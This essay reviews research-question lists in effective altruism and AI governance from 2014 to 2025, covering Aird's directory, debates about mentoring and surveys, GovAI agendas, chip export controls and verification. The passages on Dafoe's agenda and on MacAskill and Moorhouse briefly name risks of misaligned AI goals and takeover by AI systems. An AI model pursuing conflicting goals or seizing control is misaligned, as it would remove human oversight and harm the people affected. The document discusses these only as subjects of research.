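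Aird's *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021) lists 19 possible remedies, very roughly in order of promise. More and better research organisations come first, followed by training programmes such as internships, better grantmaking, and expanding Effective Thesis or creating similar services. Increasing the number of aspiring researchers comes seventeenth, because Aird thought the movement had a greater shortage of people to train and manage them. He had no systematic data behind the order and warned that it was hard to know how far to trust it.

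The seventh item on the list was a central, editable database to help people choose and carry out research projects. The idea grew out of Aird's original hopes for the directory. He planned to write a separate post about the database, hoping that someone would either make a good argument against it or build it. He was also considering funding anyone who was excited to build it.

Aird asked the managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund for their views on his remedies, and in June 2021 he reposted in full the reply from Buck Shlegeris, who assessed grants for the fund. Shlegeris was pessimistic about the database because he thought the real shortage was of mentors. He argued that people do much worse research without a mentor, and that those who have one need a database much less. A mentor can suggest a question, narrow it down and notice when it is leading nowhere.

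By Aird's estimates, mentoring is the scarcer resource because it takes much more time than assessing grants. He thought he could assess a research grant in about two hours if the applicant already had a mentor, with half an hour for talking to each of them and an hour of overhead. At that rate, he could handle four-month grants for 40 people in about five hours a week. But he suggested that mentors spend an hour or two a week on each person, or roughly 17 to 35 hours over four months. That is about ten times as long as the grant decision, or more. He wanted mentors to supervise projects they found interesting so that they would take the work seriously.

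Shlegeris made an exception for extremely promising people, for whom he thought there was already enough mentoring. He also doubted, though not confidently, that steering students towards good thesis topics would produce very useful longtermist research, because most of the relevant areas require a lot of background knowledge. If he was right, the Effective Thesis page would have the same weakness as the directory. These were one grantmaker's quick opinions, and he didn't test them against the records of people who had worked with and without mentors.

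As a middle option, Jamie Harris proposed paying people to write literature reviews, on topics they chose themselves or took from a central source such as Aird's database, and putting them in touch with reviewers. Harris was a history graduate who had written reviews on subjects from psychology to management. He had found colleagues' comments helpful, but mostly at the start and end of a project, and had done the rest largely on his own. His experience suggests that some newcomers could use a list with only a little supervision, at least for literature reviews.

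By his self-review in December 2021, Aird had given up on the database and no longer planned to publish his draft about it or strongly encourage people to work on it. He offered to explain why but gave no reasons in the review, so it isn't certain that Shlegeris had persuaded him. The change does fit Shlegeris's argument. Aird wrote that he was now concentrating on other things, such as making more good mentorship available through training programmes, expanding research organisations, and sharing advice on research and management. He had ranked organisations and training programmes above the database from the start, and in June he had described mentorship and management as a really important bottleneck.

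Effective Thesis later built something close to what Aird had proposed. It sought funding on the website Manifund, in *To match the highest-potential research questions with the students and researchers*, to gather the top questions in each cause area, with research organisations helping to collect and check them. The request attracted no bids, but according to a later update, four databases were online. Effective Thesis also uses their page, *Research Questions databases*, to invite students to join a community and experienced researchers to become mentors.

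## Where did the lists stand in AI governance research, and how well have they aged?

Researchers had been publishing questions about advanced AI and how to govern it for at least six years when Aird posted the directory. Specialists wrote most of the detailed questions, before and after he posted it.

### Agendas from 2014 to 2018

The oldest dated entry in the directory's governance part is Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 list on "superintelligence strategy", or how people should prepare for AI far more capable than themselves. Other list-makers soon drew on it. The Future of Life Institute thanked Muehlhauser for it in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. AI Impacts mentioned it in *List of multipolar research projects*, which records ideas from a January 2015 workshop on "multipolar" futures, in which power is spread among several advanced AI systems or their owners.

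Some of these early lists came with practical help. AI Impacts marked the projects more likely to have specific questions and feasible methods, though it didn't rank them. The Future of Life Institute addressed its document partly to potential grantees and encouraged them to propose similar topics. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser described one project in more detail, in which a researcher would list concrete ways that an AI able to outperform people at any intellectual job might gain influence over world affairs. They suggested methods, said the project needed somebody who knew a broad range of computer science and robotics, and warned that few venues were likely to publish the result. Aird later hoped someone would attach this sort of guidance to every question in the directory.

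The Centre for the Governance of AI published a much broader agenda in August 2018. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, describes the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. He divides it into three clusters:

- **The technical landscape:** what AI might be able to do, how fast it is improving, and how hard it is to make safe.
- **AI politics:** how companies, governments, researchers and the public will compete or cooperate, including surveillance, inequality and arms races.
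- **Ideal governance:** which values and institutions people would choose if they could design the transition.

To explain the urgency, Dafoe asks readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects AI to reach superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. He asks what advice anyone could give the laboratory or the governments watching it. He also names four routes to catastrophe. AI could make dictatorships very hard to remove, or set off a war between great powers. People could build systems whose goals conflict with human values. Competition could also force everyone to keep giving up what they care about to stay powerful.

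Aird covered dictatorship and war too, but mostly outside the AI branch of Crucial Questions. Dafoe treats them as consequences of AI, so his agenda is a better starting point for someone who has already chosen the field. Still, Dafoe admits it can feel like a "firehose" to a newcomer and that getting up to speed can take several months. He deliberately avoids saying which work should come first. He thought he could recommend priorities to a particular person, but he believed researchers as a group should spread out according to their skills and interests.

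### The Centre's 2021 ideas

Three years later, the Centre published a list that was easier for students to use. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collects 18 projects from people at or around the Centre, each with a named author. The projects range from a few months' work to enough for a PhD. Many entries explain why the question matters, where to look for evidence and what might go wrong.

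Jeffrey Ding's entry on military accidents points out that software can work as intended and still contribute to a disaster, though people tend to picture an AI accident as a malfunction. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that the ship's combat system had performed flawlessly, but the crew had to call up key information on smaller screens, which failed them under stress. Ding suggests reviewing similar cases, names an online forum on computer risks as a source, and proposes studying how the navy avoided another such incident over the next thirty years. This project wouldn't settle Aird's much broader question about autonomous weapons and existential risk, but a researcher could start on it the same week.

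Other entries are just as practical. Waqar Zaidi wanted to know whether civilian experts really influenced American nuclear strategy after 1945, since this might indicate how much influence AI governance researchers could have. He thought published sources would be almost enough. Ben Garfinkel wanted to know how many futurists in the 1980s and 1990s believed that nanotechnology might soon cause human extinction, and whether the belief was reasonable. He suggested talking to people who had taken part in the debates or at least known of them, such as Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson.

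Anderljung and Carlier also invited anyone interested to write to the Centre, which might be able to find them a mentor, an adviser or collaborators, or tell them that somebody was already doing the project. Aird made a looser offer in Crucial Questions. He invited people who wanted to do such work to get in touch and guessed that he or Convergence would be happy to talk or work with them, but he didn't mention mentors. When he added the Centre's ideas to the directory, he said he would like to hear later how many people had filled in the Centre's form and how much good had come of it. The reply he received expressed hope that it would help but included no numbers, so it isn't clear that the extra detail and support led to more finished research.

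In the Centre's post, Anderljung and Carlier recommended seven other sources of projects, including Dafoe's agenda, Muehlhauser's 2014 list and 80,000 Hours' list by discipline, but they left out Aird's directory and Crucial Questions. One short reading list is weak evidence of how specialists regarded Aird's lists, but the omission fits the earlier finding that the directory was most useful to other list-makers. The 80,000 Hours list, for example, drew substantially on the directory.

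### Is it worth asking longtermists what they think?

Aird had suggested collecting data on what longtermists believed about his crucial questions. A reader liked the idea and proposed a series of surveys. In August 2020 Max Daniel replied under Aird's post that he used to think the same but had become sceptical. Daniel had run internal surveys of this kind at two research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the organisation now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He found the results too hard to interpret to guide anyone's goals, and he never published them.

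He first struggled to decide what to ask. Researchers write long papers on how to distinguish types of AI risk, so a survey question can't easily do it in a sentence. Even after he settled on a wording, respondents understood it in different ways, and their answers varied enormously. He doubted that the numbers meant much. He thought many people had no stable view on the probabilities he wanted and more or less made up a figure when asked.

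Aird asked whether such surveys might still reduce uncertainty a little, since people are rarely either certain or completely ignorant. He also thought Daniel's disappointing findings were worth knowing, because outsiders might wrongly assume that researchers at a place like the Future of Humanity Institute broadly agreed with one another.

Daniel accepted the second point. On the first, he thought an ideal survey would help a bit, but in practice nobody could tell the useful information from the noise. Other people had told him that surveys could do harm, because readers become anchored on the numbers or quote them out of context. He also doubted that small changes in an estimate affected decisions, such as a change from 8% to 10% in someone's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI this century. Convincing most people that the risk was really 0.1% would make a large difference, but he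 knew of no research that could do this. Some people already believed 0.1% and others 10%, and they didn't fully understand each other's reasons.

By the end their views were close. Aird agreed that further work was unlikely to shift expert estimates by much more than a factor of two. He still wanted to publish the estimates because many people didn't know that experts considered AI far more dangerous than asteroids, and Daniel said he hadn't thought about that use. Daniel had also softened his first comment, saying that surveys could be valuable if they put a few carefully chosen questions to carefully chosen people.

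Two years later, Aird helped run a survey, which MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) describe in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, they wrote to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 responded (about 47%). Open Philanthropy, a major funder in the field, commissioned the work from Rethink Priorities.

The main part of the survey covered 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI" but less specific than a particular project. The survey's example from global health was developing a better malaria vaccine. Respondents said how they would feel about money going to each of the 53 goals. They also described their "theory of victory", a broad plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI well, and estimated the size of the risk and when such AI would arrive.

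Muehlhauser, by then a grantmaker, had explained the need for this in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He found it hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. If the experts surveyed don't know either, averaging their answers won't tell a funder what works, though the survey can reveal options the funder had overlooked and disagreements that deserve attention. The survey met Daniel's condition about choosing respondents carefully, but it covered 53 goals, far more than a few questions, and its items on risk and timing were the kind he trusted least.

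A different survey suggests that agreement depends heavily on what people are asked. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety and governance practices for AI companies. For all but one practice, most respondents at least somewhat agreed that companies should adopt it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is much easier to picture than a probability of extinction. But Daniel's worry about wording still applies, since two experts can endorse "third-party audits" and have very different audits in mind.

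Aird and MaxRa didn't include their findings in the post. Readers at first had to request access to a folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the request system had reached its limit on individual users. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Rethink Priorities' survey post, a co-author wrote that two training programmes had put the report on their reading lists. This is firmer evidence of use by newcomers than Aird had for the directory. The co-author also regretted that the survey came just before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and said readers might notice odd omissions as a result.

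### Later lists

The lists written after ChatGPT's release are much closer to current policy. Barnard and Robertson wrote *AI governance and strategy* after the EU passed its AI Act. They organise it by theme, and for most themes they explain how research might reduce risk, summarise past work and suggest a few questions. The themes include computing power, corporate governance, information security and "evals", which are tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. None of these has a heading in Crucial Questions.

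Barnard mainly complained that there was too little good empirical work. Researchers had written many case studies of regulation in other industries, but he knew of no statistical estimate of how much a new regulatory agency typically reduces accidents. He also asked how to stop companies from gaming safety tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions, and what made the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals so effective. These questions are narrower than most of Aird's and would suit someone trained in statistics or history. The authors acknowledged that neither had held a job in AI governance and that Barnard had been an independent researcher for less than a year.

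Some commentators had advised junior researchers against working on AI strategy and forecasting because it is easy to be vague. Barnard and Robertson saw some merit in this advice and urged anyone who tried such work to find a solid method first. The warning applies to Crucial Questions, because Aird's tree consists almost entirely of strategic questions, with links to reading but no methods.

Jaime and Teun, from the European network ENAIS, took an approach more like Aird's in the directory. Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, they spent less than 30 hours gathering project ideas from other people's posts, nearly all from the previous 14 months. They didn't check whether anyone had finished the projects or remove ones they disagreed with. One entry is a proposal for a platform for reporting AI incidents, with a note that such a platform already exists.

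Most of their entries describe something to make or do, such as a design for logging computer chips' activity in a way that reveals tampering, a lawsuit over a chatbot's false statements, or a letter to a member of parliament. It is clear what each entry would produce, but the reasons for producing it, which Aird had tried to supply in Crucial Questions, are harder to find. The 2023 literature review *Advanced AI governance* helps describe this change by distinguishing work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options, and work that recommends particular policies. Crucial Questions belongs mostly to the first kind, and much of the ENAIS list belongs to the other two.

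Broad questions came back in 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments and companies would then face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, and could not always leave them to future AI systems. The paper calls these problems "grand challenges". They include a takeover by AI systems or by the people who control them, new weapons such as drone swarms, and the lack of any law on the rights of digital beings or on who owns resources in space.

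MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting some preparations early, including designing institutions for the new areas of law, building AI tools that improve collective decisions, and removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI. They also want the politicians and executives with the most power over the technology to be competent and accountable.

Crucial Questions included several of these subjects five years earlier. Aird asked whether people would create sentient digital beings, whether some would come about by accident, and whether humanity would expand into space. He placed these questions under the long-run value of the future, far from the AI branch. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat them as questions that AI could soon force people to decide. The questions have therefore aged well, but their placement now looks misleading, because anyone who reads only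 the AI branch will miss them.

### Three questions, some years on

**Would clearer evidence of danger lead people to behave better?** Aird asked this in Crucial Questions more than two years before ChatGPT, and governments became more active after its release. Barnard and Robertson describe President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the EU's AI Act and British plans for regulation. Companies also adopted responsible scaling policies, which commit them to stronger precautions as their models become more capable.

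This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite answer Aird's question. ChatGPT showed the public AI's abilities rather than its dangers, and governments may have been responding to excitement or economic competition. Governments can also reverse their response, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025. New rules don't necessarily lead to safer conduct, and Barnard and Robertson could find no statistical estimate of whether non-binding standards reduce accidents in other industries. Scaling policies might provide a better test. A researcher could look for cases where a company found a dangerous ability in its own model, and check whether it then accepted a delay or a loss of revenue.

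In the Centre's 2021 collection, Anderljung asked what the United States should do about China's access to advanced chips. China couldn't make the most advanced chips and relied on imports. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington argued that the US and its allies should keep China dependent on imports by restricting exports of chip-making equipment, and then use that dependence to monitor or limit certain uses of the chips.

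Anderljung saw advantages in the plan but thought the US should use the bottleneck sparingly. He expected most of its value to come from keeping the two countries dependent on each other and letting the US see where the chips went. Broad restrictions would push China to build its own industry, and the US would then lose its influence. He guessed that American policymakers would find it very difficult to hold back.

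That guess proved right. The Biden administration adopted controls in 2022 and tightened them in 2023, with Dutch and Japanese cooperation. According to Barnard and Robertson, the controls were meant to keep China's most advanced chip production as far behind as possible and, more narrowly, to deny technology to its military. That goes well beyond the targeted approach Anderljung preferred.

The effects were less clear. Barnard and Robertson still listed the controls' impact on Chinese companies as a question for research, and asked whether China could retaliate by withholding the raw materials that chip-makers need. They also questioned the assumption that computing power was the main constraint on AI development. There were only a few leading AI laboratories even when many more companies could afford the computing power, so the constraint may have been something else, such as skilled researchers.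 If so, export controls would do less to slow Chinese AI than their supporters hope, even if they stopped every restricted chip from reaching China.

In his 2021 agenda, Aird raised a treaty on autonomous weapons and the problem of verification separately. The question of whether such a treaty could be verified was already several years old. The Future of Life Institute had asked in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* whether a ban could be enforced in practice and whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to write one.

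Inspectors first need a definition of what they are looking for. The same drone might wait for a person to approve each strike or choose targets by itself, and the difference could be a software setting that its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Counting drones would therefore reveal little. Inspectors might learn more from records of how an army used its weapons, but few armies would want to share them.

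Researchers have made more progress on a related problem, how to verify agreements on the training of very large AI models. Barnard and Robertson cite work that takes nuclear arms control as a model. The ENAIS list includes projects on tracking chips, detecting data centres and proving what computation a developer ran. These methods rely on the fact that training a leading model takes many chips, which are hard to hide. A small weapon can run its software on ordinary hardware, so most of the methods wouldn't apply to it. A researcher who took up Aird's question today would find useful general ideas about verification but would still have to solve the problems specific to weapons.

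### Aird's work after the lists

Aird himself moved away from making lists. When he published the survey in March 2023, he advertised in a comment under it for a research manager to supervise people working on extreme risks from AI. He co-founded and co-directed the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, then worked at RAND, the American research organisation. According to Longview Philanthropy's profile of him, he became an associate director of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, having joined its predecessor in its first months and helped it grow to more than 100 people.

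Aird now leads AI grantmaking at Longview and is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2021 he ranked research organisations, training programmes and better grantmaking highest among his remedies, and he has since worked on all three. He sits on the board of MATS, a training programme that matches new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Jaime and Teun include a proposal for a mentorship scheme in their list and note that MATS already runs one.
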